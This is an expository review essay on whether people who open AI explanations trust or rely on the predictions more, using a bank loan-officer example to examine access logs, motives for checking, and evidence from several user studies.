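# Consulting AI Explanations and Trusting AI Predictions: The Evidence and the Limits of Access Logs

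## The question and the terms it depends on

Decision-support systems, which are used in hospitals, schools and businesses, give a person a prediction or recommendation and leave the decision to that person. Many can also give some explanation of a prediction, and some show it only when the user asks. The software usually logs these requests, so whoever runs the system builds up a long record of who opened which explanation and what they then decided. That record is a natural place to look for evidence of trust. The question is whether people who open explanations more often also trust the predictions more. Studies point in both directions, partly because the terms in the question can mean several different things.

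A bank's loan officer, for example, might see an applicant's income, loan amount and credit history on her screen, next to a system's prediction of a 31 percent risk of default. Because that risk is over the bank's limit, the system also displays the word "decline". She can click a link marked "why?" to see an explanation before she accepts or overrides the prediction. The system records each step with the time: prediction shown at 10:02:11, explanation opened at 10:02:40 and closed nine seconds later, prediction accepted at 10:03:05. This time-stamped record is the access log. It doesn't record what she did while the explanation was open, or whether she was inclined to approve the loan before she saw the prediction.

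Two loan-approval experiments used set-ups close to this one. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 participants judged from eleven facts whether each loan applicant was creditworthy, and one group had a dashboard where they could open explanations of the AI's prediction under separate tabs. In the *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), the web page logged every decision and every request for an explanation. That study measured trust with a questionnaire that participants filled in after finishing their cases, not from the log.

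### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is information a system gives about why it made a particular prediction. On the loan officer's screen, it could be a factor list showing that debt relative to income weighed most, followed by two missed payments and a short time in the current job. The study by He and colleagues generated its factor lists with SHAP, a method that calculates how strongly each input counts for or against the prediction. An explanation could also be a written justification, such as a couple of sentences saying that the applicant already owes a lot for someone on that income and has recently paid late. Or it could be a source link, labeled "based on the March bank statement", that opens the statement.

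The source link is an explanation, since it tells the officer what the prediction was based on. The bank statement it leads to is evidence, meaning the underlying documents or data against which she can check the prediction. People may well use the two differently. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, participants who made more use of the explanations trusted the system more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence trusted it less. Both associations were small, but a bank whose software recorded both kinds of click as "details viewed" would be combining behaviors that were linked to trust in opposite ways.

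An on-demand explanation stays hidden until the user asks for it with a click, a hover or a question. Many studies instead show explanations automatically. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether university students would graduate or drop out. About half of the participants saw, next to every prediction, the three facts that counted most towards it, highlighted in red or green. Researchers can use such a study to learn what happens when a designer adds explanations to a screen, but not to learn about people who open explanations, since these are always visible. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 user studies, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note that static explanations are still more common than interactive ones. Much of the literature on explanations and trust therefore bears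 only indirectly on the question about people who open them.

### Opening, trusting, relying

Opening is the logged event of displaying an explanation. If the officer clicks "why?", the phone rings, and she closes the panel without reading it, the log still records an opening. Consulting means opening an explanation and attending to its content. The officer would have consulted the explanation if she had read that two missed payments counted against the applicant and wondered whether the bank had recorded them correctly. She might still think the system worthless, so consulting an explanation does not show whether she trusts the system.

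Trust is an attitude, the user's willingness to depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The standard reference is *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004) of research on people and automated machinery. They found that earlier writers had treated trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour, and ordered these using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In their words, "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". An operator can trust a machine and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. Newer work keeps this division. For instance, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates willingness to accept vulnerability from whether people act on the advice. In the bank, trust is what the officer reports when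 asked in a survey whether she would be comfortable letting the system's ratings stand. She can report high trust and still override today's prediction because she knows that the applicant has just sold a house and paid off the debts.

Agreement means that the final decision matches the prediction, for whatever reason. If the officer had already decided to decline before she saw the system's "decline" rating, she agreed with the prediction, but it did not affect her decision. Reliance means that the prediction changed or settled the decision, as when she was inclined to approve, saw the 31 percent, and declined. The log entry is the same in both cases. Spillner and colleagues note that some of their participants may have agreed with the AI often simply because they and the AI tended to reach the same answer. Telling agreement from reliance requires some record of what the person would have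 decided alone.

People can also rely on advice without trusting its source, or trust the source without relying on the advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option available, and of another who trusts the adviser in general but thinks this particular piece of advice is mistaken. Similarly, a loan officer whose manager questions every override may follow predictions she doesn't trust. Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of .25 between participants' reported trust and how often they changed their minds to match the AI, so trust accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in that behaviour. In *Show me the evidence*, the correlation between trust and following the AI's recommendation was higher, at .425, or about 18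 percent of the variation. Trust and reliance are therefore related, but much too weakly for anyone to infer one from the other.

Overreliance is following a prediction that is wrong. For example, a typing error turns one missed payment into eleven, the system rates a sound applicant as a bad risk, and the officer declines the loan. Appropriate reliance is following correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. Over a month, an officer who relies appropriately declines the applicants the system rightly flagged and rejects the prediction based on the typing error. Researchers define these terms differently. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten counted any acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. Another ten used the narrower definition of Schemmer and colleagues, who count it only when the person was right at first and the wrong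 advice changed the decision. An officer who would have declined the sound applicant anyway is overrelying by the first definition but not the second. The broader definition suits a log like the bank's better, because the log doesn't record what the officer would have decided before seeing the prediction. But it still requires knowing which predictions were wrong, and when a bank declines a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

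These distinctions matter because papers can label the same measurement differently. *Show me the evidence* reports a correlation of .26 between participants' "subjective trust" and their use of explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation and the same regression result, including the standard error, but calls the attitude "subjective reliance". A reader going by the labels would count two findings, one about trust and one about reliance, though both evidently come from a single set of numbers. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge financial advice from AI, recommends measuring trust and reliance separately and, where possible, observing whether users accept, reject or verify the advice as well as asking what they intend to do.

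### Three questions in one

Even with the terms defined, the original question can be read in three ways. The bank could ask whether officers who click "why?" on most applications report more trust than colleagues who seldom do. It could ask whether a single officer, across her cases, trusts a prediction more when she opens its explanation than when she doesn't. Or it could ask whether opening the explanation causes trust, so that the same officer, on the same application, would trust the prediction more after opening the explanation than without it.

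The answers can differ, and can even have opposite signs. *Disentangling within- and between-subject correlations in cognitive models* (Donzallaz, Stevenson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker: people who type fast make fewer errors than people who type slowly, but any one person makes more errors when typing faster. In the bank, the people who open explanations most often could be the ones who trust the system most. Each of them could still have less trust in the predictions whose explanations they open than in the rest, because they click when a rating looks odd.

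Neither comparison settles the causal question. *These are not the effects you are looking for* (Rohrer and Murayama, 2023) defines a causal effect for one person on one occasion as the difference between two outcomes, only one of which happens. Here, the outcomes are the officer's trust if she opens the explanation and her trust if she doesn't. Comparing her with herself over many applications helps because it removes the influence of stable traits, such as a suspicious temperament, but it doesn't remove the influence of things that vary from case to case. For example, gaps in an applicant's employment history may both prompt her to open the explanation and lower her trust in the prediction. Opened cases would then show lower trust even if opening the explanation had no effect. This problem is called self-selection. Users decide for themselves when to open an explanation, so opened and unopened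 cases differ from the start.

Which of the three questions matters depends on what someone needs to decide. A training manager who wants to find officers who doubt the system needs only the comparison between persons. She doesn't need to know why frequent openers trust the system more or less. A designer deciding whether to make the "why?" link bigger needs the causal answer.

### From a log to a conclusion about trust

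Suppose an analyst at the bank has nothing but the access log. Officers who open many explanations, the analyst finds, accept 90 percent of the system's predictions, and officers who open few accept 75 percent. The analyst concludes that consulting explanations builds trust. Getting from those figures to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. An opening means that the officer read the explanation.
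2. Agreement means reliance, so that accepted predictions are ones that changed or settled the decision.
3. Reliance means trust.
4. The association reflects an effect of opening.

Any of the four premises can fail while the other three hold. An officer who reaches the same answer as the system on her own for 90 percent of applications will agree with it 90 percent of the time without relying on it, however carefully she reads the explanations. And the first three premises could all be true of a bank where opening explanations has no effect, if the officers who already trusted the system were also the ones curious about how it worked.

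Not every study or question needs all four. A trust questionnaire, like the one in the *Preliminary Quantitative Study*, makes the second and third unnecessary, since nobody has to infer the attitude from the decisions. The fourth matters only for claims about cause. The first is unnecessary if the question is only about clicking, but necessary for any claim that the content of the explanation made the difference. An analyst with a log and no questionnaire needs all four to claim that reading explanations builds trust.

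### Two predictions

There are two plausible stories about what the association between opening and trust should look like, and they predict opposite signs.

One is that explanations persuade, so people who open more of them will trust the predictions more. An officer who reads a fluent account of why the applicant is a bad risk has reasons for the prediction as well as a number. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research finding that people who receive long written explanations tend to believe the plausible-sounding ones without closely checking their accuracy. He and colleagues concluded that their explanation interfaces had worked as "persuasive technology". Participants with the dashboard ended up agreeing with the AI on 86 percent of applications, compared with 74 percent for participants with no explanations. Because the groups were randomly assigned, that comparison measures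 the effect of having explanations available. It doesn't show that participants who opened more explanations trusted the AI more.

The other possibility is that people open explanations when they doubt a prediction, so those who open more will trust the AI less. The officer clicks "why?" because a rating surprised her, and accepts unsurprising ratings without checking. In the interviews behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to its end users, participants trusted the AI more and had less motive to look at explanations when the prediction matched their expectations. One might "not even waste my time" on them. A few still wanted to look, for instance to have reasons ready for someone else. Some philosophers would go further and define trusting something as refraining from checking on it. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) discusses this view,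 known as trust as anti-monitoring.

The two accounts imply correlations of opposite sign, but both mechanisms can operate in the same person. An officer may open an explanation because she doubts the prediction, then come to trust it because of what she reads. If doubt and persuasion both happen often enough, the bank's figures could show no association between opening explanations and trust, even if both effects are strong.

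## Why people open explanations, and why they avoid them

Whether people who open many explanations trust or doubt an AI system's predictions depends largely on why they open them. A loan officer who clicks "why?" because a rating looks wrong starts out more doubtful than one who needs a reason to put in the rejection letter. Researchers were already studying such motives in the 1990s with knowledge-based systems, which applied rules collected from human experts and let users ask how or why they had arrived at their advice. Gregor and Benbasat's 1999 review of that research, *Explanations from intelligent systems*, concluded that explanations matter to people in three situations: when something in the output looks anomalous, when they want to learn, and when they lack knowledge they need for their own part of the work. Of these three situations, only the first gives people a reason to doubt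 the system.

### Surprise

Users of these older systems who thought aloud as they worked tended to ask for an explanation when they couldn't make sense of something odd in the output. But the problem could lie in the user's own knowledge as easily as in the system. A student who asks why the system rates a company's liquidity as poor may doubt the rating, or may not know what liquidity is. *An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (Mao, 1995) recorded 26 experienced professionals and 29 accounting students thinking aloud during a financial analysis, while the computer logged their requests. People who lacked the relevant knowledge had trouble understanding the system's recommendations, and the more detailed explanations helped most when a concept was unfamiliar.

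People should be less likely to consult an explanation when a prediction matches their expectations, as the interviews for *EUCA* suggested. However, the 32 laypeople interviewed were discussing mock-ups of AI systems, so they were describing what they would do. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) measured the actual behavior of 283 participants, who first judged alone whether a student would graduate, then saw the AI's suggestion, in most groups with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. When the AI agreed with their first choice, they spent about 54 percent as long on the final answer as when it disagreed.

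Participants in the experiment finished the final step faster when the AI agreed with them, but this is weak evidence that they skipped the explanations. One group got no explanations, and the researchers found no notable difference between the groups in how much agreement shortened that step. Much of the extra time after a disagreement therefore probably went into rethinking the case. Better evidence comes from an instruction that the researchers hid in one of the explanations to test whether participants were reading. Of those who were shown it, 87 percent missed it, and in every one of those trials the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. There was no similar test after a disagreement, so nobody knows how many would have missed it then.

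For *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (1993), Dhaliwal had 80 novices and experts make financial judgments with the help of such a system. They used the fewest explanations when they agreed with the system very strongly or hardly at all, and more in between, so use didn't simply rise with disagreement. People who fully agree may have nothing to clear up, while people who completely disagree may have dismissed the advice and see no point in reading the reasons for it. If so, an officer who never clicks "why?" might trust the system completely or might have given up on it.

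*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (Dhaliwal and Benbasat, 1996) sets out a framework for studying explanation use. It lists the user's agreement with the system as a likely cause of that use, along with the user's expertise and the types of explanation available. An analyst who attributes a high acceptance rate to reading explanations is assuming the reverse, that explanation use causes agreement.

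Many people don't ask for an explanation even when the advice surprises them. *Explanation seeking and anomalous recommendation adherence*, by Jenkin, Kelley and colleagues, examines this using an imaginary online rental business. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students set a nightly price, and then a human or AI adviser recommended a higher or lower one. Only half of the students asked for the adviser's reasons, and they asked an AI less often than a human. The researchers suggest that people think AI is more competent with data but less likely to give an explanation they could understand. If so, a student could skip the explanation and still be quite confident in the recommendation. Those who did ask often kept their original price, and asking had only a limited effect on whether people followed the advice.

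Surprises can also be pleasant. Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, built a fake dating site for 227 single people. The site told them that it normally finds five "Top Picks" and then gave them two, five or ten. The researchers also randomly assigned each person a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a brief one or none. Detailed explanations raised trust when the site found more or fewer matches than it had led people to expect, and brief ones worked better when it found exactly five. (In Penn State's *To explain or not?*, a news release about the study, it is the simple explanation that helped people who got more matches than expected. The paper's own abstract gives the detailed one.)

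S. Shyam Sundar, one of the researchers, suggests in the release that people who get too few matches may think something is wrong with them, and people who get too many may think their criteria are too loose. An explanation could therefore appeal to someone who doubts herself without particularly doubting the algorithm. But because the researchers decided who got which explanation, the trust results show how an explanation affects surprised users, not whether surprised users are more likely to open one.

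### Needing an explanation to do the work

Some tasks are hard to complete without knowing how the system arrived at its output. *Explanation from knowledge-based systems and cooperative problem solving* (Gregor, 2001) reports a field experiment with 41 users of a working system for personal financial planning. People used more explanations on cooperative problems, where the user and the system both had to contribute to the method of solving them, especially if they had explored the explanations during an earlier, guided stage.

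Gregor connects this to the "production paradox" that researchers had noticed with on-line help, in which people who are busy with a task don't want to stop and learn, even if learning would make the task quicker. A cooperative problem weakens the paradox because the user can't continue the task without the knowledge. The same would be true of a loan officer who has to propose different terms to an applicant after a "decline" rating. However much she trusts the rating, she needs to know whether the problem was the size of the loan or the missed payments.

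*EUCA* gives two similar examples from the housing market. A seller may want to know why an AI valued her house as it did so that she can raise its value, while an estate agent may want to know why the AI's valuation differs from his own. Both would open the same explanation, but only the agent would open it to resolve a disagreement with the AI.

Gregor's participants who used more explanations in total also solved the problems better. The explanations may well have helped, but self-selection could also produce this result, if more careful people both read more and performed better. People who perform better also don't necessarily think better of the explanations. In Dhaliwal's experiment, greater use of explanations that came after the system's conclusions improved accuracy but didn't change how useful people judged them to be. Heavier users of explanations that came earlier, while people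 were still entering information, rated them as more useful but made no better judgments.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

People also leave explanations unread because reading them takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) used behavioural economics to model this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Someone who receives a prediction can rely on it, which takes almost no effort but leads to a mistake whenever the AI is wrong. She can instead solve the task alone or verify the prediction, perhaps with the help of an explanation. People weigh the effort and time of each option against the likely rewards, mostly without being aware of it, and take the one that seems best. On this view overreliance is a choice, so it should become less common when checking gets easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

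Vasconcelos and colleagues state the model in words, but a simple version is easy to write in symbols. Let *V* be what a correct decision is worth to the officer, *p* her estimate of the chance that the prediction is right, and *q* her chance of deciding correctly if she opens the explanation and checks. Checking costs her effort *c*. If she ignores the system and works through the application alone, her chance of being right is *a* and the effort is *d*. Her options are then worth:

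- accept the prediction unchecked: *pV*
- open the explanation and check: *qV − c*
- decide alone: *aV − d*

She prefers checking to accepting when the expected gain from checking, *(q − p)V*, exceeds the effort, *c*. She will then open the explanation unless deciding alone is even better.

Suppose a correct decision is worth $10 to her. She thinks the system is right 80 percent of the time, and she would be right 95 percent of the time if she checked or worked alone. She values the effort of checking at $1 and the effort of working alone at $4. The table starts with this case and then varies it.

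| Situation | Accept unchecked | Open and check | Decide alone | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $8.00 | $8.50 | $5.50 | Opens the explanation |
| Explanation is hard to follow (*c* = $2) | $8.00 | $7.50 | $5.50 | Accepts unchecked |
| Application is simple (*d* = $0.50) | $8.00 | $8.50 | $9.00 | Decides alone |
| She thinks the system is right 90 percent of the time | $9.00 | $8.50 | $5.50 | Accepts unchecked |
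| She thinks it is right 90 percent of the time, and a correct decision is worth $30 | $27.00 | $27.50 | $24.50 | Opens the explanation |

She leaves the explanation closed in three of these situations, but in only one of them because she is more confident in the system. When the stakes are high enough, she opens it despite that confidence.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five experiments with 731 people. Participants said which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The explanation was usually a highlighted path from the start to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the mistake.

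Explanations didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers in small mazes, which they could easily solve themselves. In the largest mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, as the model predicts, because following a highlighted path is much easier than searching a 50-by-50 grid. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes too, but didn't find a clear one. When they wrote the path out in words ("left, up, right"), the explanation was hard to use and people overrelied as much as with no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this accepted no wrong answers. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct one earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations in money, and they valued them more when the mazes were harder and the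 explanations easier to follow.

These results fit the model well, but they are only indirect evidence about why people open explanations. Participants in the explanation groups always saw the path displayed in the maze, so the researchers inferred that people had engaged with it from how few mistakes they accepted. The researchers also tried to keep differences in trust out of the experiments, for example by not telling participants how accurate the AI was. The experiments therefore support the model's implications about effort and reward, but they did not test the implication that matters most for the bank's log, that people who think better of a system check it less.

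More direct evidence that effort affects opening comes from Mao, who compared two versions of the same financial system. Both contained the same information, but one used hypertext, which let users reach the more detailed explanations through links. Novices and experts both requested more of those explanations with the links, although only the effort of asking had changed, not the quality of the advice. When an explanation seems to take no effort, people will accept it without any particular need. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) calls this the "why-not mentality", in which users tend to say yes when asked whether they want a particular explanation. A bank that made its "why?" link very prominent would get many clicks of this kind.

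Opening an explanation can also save people the effort of checking the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes an eye-tracking study of AI advice on hospital shift plans. When the advice came with explanations, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which they needed to judge the advice. The researchers interpret this as explanations replacing independent checking. Explanations did not significantly change how much advice people accepted or how confident they were. If the same thing happened at the bank, an officer who opens many explanations might be examining applicants' documents less thoroughly than a colleague who opens few.

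Later work has mostly added kinds of benefit to the model. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (Beretta and Rinzivillo, 2026) applies a framework by Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein, in which people want information because it may help them act, make them feel better, or improve their understanding of the world. Information can also have zero or negative value in each of these respects. In the symbols above, the condition for opening an explanation would become *(q − p)V + h + k > c*, where *h* is the expected effect on the officer's feelings and *k* is the value she puts on understanding. An officer with a high *k* may open explanations that can't change her decision. An officer who expects to be upset has a negative *h* and may avoid explanations that would improve her decisions.

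Beretta and Rinzivillo add that people often misjudge these values. Someone who has used a system for weeks may believe she knows how it works and skip the explanation that would have corrected her. Their position paper reports no experiment, but there is experimental evidence that people avoid explanations.

### Explanations people would rather not see

In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) had people act as loan officers for a private American lender that was issuing real $10,000 loans. There were 2,512 participants, according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*. They saw pairs of unemployed applicants, with details including income, race, gender and family size. In each pair, the AI rated one applicant's risk of default at under 10 percent and the other's at over 90 percent. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer applicant, or override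 it and fund both. Many could also choose whether to see an explanation first.

Chan randomly varied what participants could earn. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary by the research library Altiorem, some received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received $1 only if the loan was repaid. The second group therefore shared the lender's financial interest.

Roughly 80 percent of participants chose to see the risk predictions but only about 45 percent chose to see explanations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. These percentages may not describe the same people, because the plan Chan (2025) registered before the experiment, in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, offered the choice about predictions to only about a quarter of participants.

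People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to ask for the prediction and less likely to ask for the explanation. Altiorem reports that avoidance rose by 8.8 percentage points, and the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports a rise of about 10 points where the experiment drew attention to fairness. The difference almost vanished when Chan replaced race and gender with arbitrary details, and it also shrank when he described the explanations as purely financial. So these participants were avoiding explanations that might reveal discrimination in a prediction they wanted to use, rather than extra reading in general. Chan describes the pattern as consistent with "willful ignorance".

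In the maze experiments, paying people for correct answers made them accept fewer of the AI's mistakes, but Chan's bonus made people avoid explanations. These results are compatible because checking the path makes a maze solver more likely to earn the bonus, whereas Chan's participants already had a prediction of which borrower was likely to repay. An explanation could mainly give them a moral reason to act against their own interest. In the extended model, a higher *V* does little to encourage checking if *q* is barely above *p*, and the bonus may also have made *h* more negative.

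Participants had some reason to expect this discomfort, because explanations did change decisions. According to Altiorem's summary, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it had penalized non-White or female borrowers. The effect stayed the same after Chan accounted for their estimates of the AI's future performance, so they were rejecting predictions as unfair while still believing them to be accurate. An analyst at the bank who saw an officer open an explanation and then override the prediction would probably have attributed the override to distrust.

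Chan's second experiment left out fairness and tested whether people recognize a useful explanation when offered one. Participants had to guess whether an earlier borrower had repaid a loan. An AI had labeled the borrower "high risk", possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the reason. Then they learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate full-time.

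That fact should have made the explanation worth more, because only the explanation could show whether the gap was the reason for the label. If it was, the participant now knew that the AI had misread the gap and could discount the label. Otherwise, the label still deserved attention. Yet the amount people were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when Chan led them through the reasoning.

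People apparently felt they already knew enough, when they had just acquired the knowledge that made the explanation useful. Loan officers are often in the same position because they know things about an applicant that the system doesn't. An officer might therefore leave an explanation closed in the cases where she could have used it to correct the prediction, even if she trusts the prediction no more than usual.

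### Habits and personality

Some people like to know how things work. Psychologists measure this with a trait called need for cognition, a person's willingness to do demanding thinking that nobody requires. On the questionnaire, people report, for example, whether they prefer complex problems to simple ones. According to *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people who score high seek out more information and process it more deeply in areas including advertising, health communication and web use.

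With AI advice, the trait seems to matter mainly when people have some choice about how much to think. The literature review in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found differences between high and low scorers almost exclusively in experiments where users could request explanations or had to decide alone before seeing the AI's advice. The exception was a design in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) that gave people an explanation but no recommendation. They had to work out which decision the explanation supported, and high scorers benefited more.

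Vasconcelos and colleagues always displayed their explanations. They expected the trait to affect how much explanations reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, but found no such effect. They saw signs of one in the medium mazes, but only in an exploratory analysis. One possible reason they mention is that the hardest mazes were so difficult that nearly everyone was inclined to rely on the AI.

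These results make it likely that high scorers open more explanations of AI predictions, though none of them measures this directly. That would affect comparisons between officers, because an officer who enjoys puzzles could open most explanations whatever she thought of the system. At a bank with many such officers, the opening rate would partly reflect personality.

Dhaliwal found that experts and novices used similar proportions of the available explanations but preferred different types. In Mao's experiment, experts asked relatively more often how the system had reached a conclusion, while novices asked more often why a conclusion mattered or what the system's overall strategy was. A log would show this difference only if it recorded the type of each explanation opened, not just the number of openings.

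### One click, several motives

Some people open explanations because they may have to answer to someone else. A few *EUCA* participants, for example, wanted to have reasons ready for another person. Chan's participants also had reason to worry about what others would think. According to Altiorem, when people could reduce the earnings of decision-makers who had accepted a biased recommendation, they imposed penalties 51 percent higher on those who had chosen not to find out about the bias. If the bank required its officers to justify every rejection, they might open every explanation for a rejected application, and the log would mostly reflect the bank's rules.

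People might also open an explanation to confirm their own opinion. Beretta and Rinzivillo describe a user who already agrees with a recommendation, reads the reasons for it with interest and skips the caveats. This motive would go with fairly high trust, but there is little evidence that it produces many clicks. Dhaliwal's participants used few explanations when they agreed with the system most strongly, so perhaps most people who agree don't feel the need to look.

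Suppose a loan officer opens four explanations in one morning. She opens the first because the rating seems far too high, the second because she has never seen the system handle a self-employed applicant, the third because her manager wants a written reason, and the fourth because she has already decided to decline and wants to see that she was right. The access log records all four as the same event, even though she has little trust in the first prediction and probably a fair amount in the fourth, which agreed with her. Her reasons for opening the second and third are compatible with any level of trust.

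## Studies in which heavier use of explanations goes with more trust

Few studies have measured both how much people used explanations and how much they trusted or followed the system. Three of them found a positive link, but each measured something different. In an experiment with insolvency professionals, experts who used more explanations followed the system's recommendations more. In *Show me the evidence*, people who said they had based more of their decisions on explanations reported more trust. In a study of tutoring software, students who opened explanations trusted the software's hints more than students who had none available. None of these results shows that opening more explanations raises trust.

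### Insolvency experts and a working expert system

The insolvency experiment had 146 participants. The 64 partners and managers counted as experts, and the 82 less senior staff counted as novices. They all used a fully functioning knowledge-based system to make a complex professional judgment. Most earlier experiments had used simulated systems, which generally gave explanations only after the recommendation.

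This system offered explanations at two points. Feedforward explanations were available while the user was entering information, and described in general terms how the pieces of information related to each other. Feedback explanations came after the recommendation and gave the reasons for it, so only they explained a particular prediction. At the bank, the loan officer typing in an applicant's debts might read in a feedforward explanation that the system compares debt with income. In a feedback explanation, she would read that this applicant's debts are too high for his income.

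Novices used more feedforward explanations and looked up more definitions than experts did. Experts used more feedback explanations and preferred explanations of procedure. This makes sense if novices mostly needed help understanding the task, and experts already had an opinion to compare with the system's.

The more feedback explanations experts used, the more they adhered to the recommendation. This result is about reliance or agreement, not trust.

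A response that grows with the amount of exposure is called a dose-response pattern. It would be strong evidence of an effect if the researchers had decided at random how many explanations each expert read, but the experts chose their own dose. Suppose a firm has three kinds of expert, and that explanations never change anyone's decision:

| Expert's opinion of the system | Explanations opened per ten cases | Recommendations followed |
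|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 60 percent |
| Middling | 3 | 75 percent |
| High | 5 | 90 percent |

People who think more highly of the system could plausibly open more explanations. An analyst would then see adherence rise steadily with use, even if every expert would have followed just as many recommendations without opening any explanations. Someone who expects to accept a recommendation may still want reasons to put on file, and Dhaliwal's participants used few explanations when they hardly agreed with the system.

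If general enthusiasm for the system fully explained the pattern, the pattern would probably appear among novices too, but the researchers reported it only for experts. This counts only slightly against enthusiasm as the full explanation, because novices used fewer feedback explanations, which would have made a similar pattern among them harder to detect.

### Trust and reported use in a fact-checking experiment

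The participants in *Show me the evidence* were 208 people recruited online. Each saw eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model had labeled each claim true or false and given its certainty as a percentage, and half of its labels were correct. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

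The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group saw explanations of the verdict, and another saw explanations of why the AI was more or less certain. The third group saw an "explanation" that only repeated the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could also click to open the two documents the AI had used as evidence.

After each decision, participants ticked what they had based it on, such as the AI's explanation, the evidence or their own knowledge. At the end they filled in a ten-item trust questionnaire, with items such as whether the AI was honest and competent and whether they would feel comfortable acting on its information. The more people trusted the AI, the more they followed its verdicts (*r* = .425), the more often they said they had used its explanations (*r* = .26) and the less often they said they had used the evidence (*r* = −.29).

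A correlation of .26 means trust accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in explanation use. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 58 percent of people with above-average trust would be above-average users of explanations, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. With 208 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be from about .13 to .38. Explanation use is therefore probably linked to trust, but it would be a poor way to identify which individuals trust the system.

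This study also measures "use" differently from an access log. The explanations were already on the screen, so nobody had to open them, and the researchers relied on what participants said afterwards. Participants who accepted a verdict had an obvious reason to tick "AI explanation", since the explanation supported that verdict. But someone who read every explanation closely and then rejected the verdict because of the documents might tick only "evidence", and would count as a light user.

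There is some reason to be cautious about these self-reports. Participants whose "explanation" contained no reasons still said they had used it for 34 percent of their decisions. Participants also reported using explanations more when the AI was right (55.5 percent of decisions) than when it was wrong (48.1 percent), and they accepted far more of its verdicts when it was right. The correlation between trust and explanation use may therefore partly reflect the correlation between trust and following the AI.

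The paper's correlations between trust and following the AI are hard to reconcile. It reports a correlation of .425 across all participants but negative correlations within every group (−.35, −.17 and −.35). This can happen only if the groups differ a lot, with the more trusting groups also following the AI much more. These groups hardly differed. Their average trust scores were 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0 out of 50, and they used 52, 58 and 54 percent of the verdicts.

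The paper doesn't explain the contradiction. The positive figure matches the regression reported beside it. The three negative figures average −.29, the same as the correlation between trust and use of evidence, so perhaps they describe evidence use and were mislabeled. That is only a guess, and the figures can't support any conclusion until the contradiction is resolved.

### Students who could open explanations of hints

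*Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) comes closer to the situation at the bank because its participants chose whether to open explanations and the software logged each time they did. They were learning an algorithm for solving problems with constraints, and the software gave hints when it estimated that they needed help. Of the 47 people who received hints, 30 could open explanations of why and how the software had chosen a hint, and the other 17 could not.

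Of the 30, 24 opened at least one explanation, and on average they opened explanations for three quarters of their hints. These 24 gave higher ratings than the 17 to the statement "I trust the system to deliver appropriate hints", and the effect was fairly large (*r* = .41). The 24 also found the hints more helpful and were keener to have them again, though they didn't learn significantly more.

Excluding the other six people, who never opened an explanation, weakens the comparison. The researchers reasoned correctly that unopened explanations could not have affected anyone's opinion, but the 17 people in the comparison group presumably included some who would also have ignored explanations, and those people stayed in. If they made up a fifth of the group, as in the other group, that would be about three people.

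Suppose that explanations have no effect on trust, and that people inclined to open them rate their trust at 4 out of 5 while everyone else rates it at 2. The 24 openers would then average 4.0, and the comparison group, with 14 people of the first type and three of the second, would average about 3.6, so explanations would wrongly appear to raise trust.

However, three of the six said the hints were already clear enough, and may have trusted them as much as anyone did. The other three didn't want the hints, and one of them had skipped the explanation because the hint hadn't seemed useful. Leaving out all six could therefore have biased the comparison in either direction. Comparing all 30 with the 17 would have avoided the problem.

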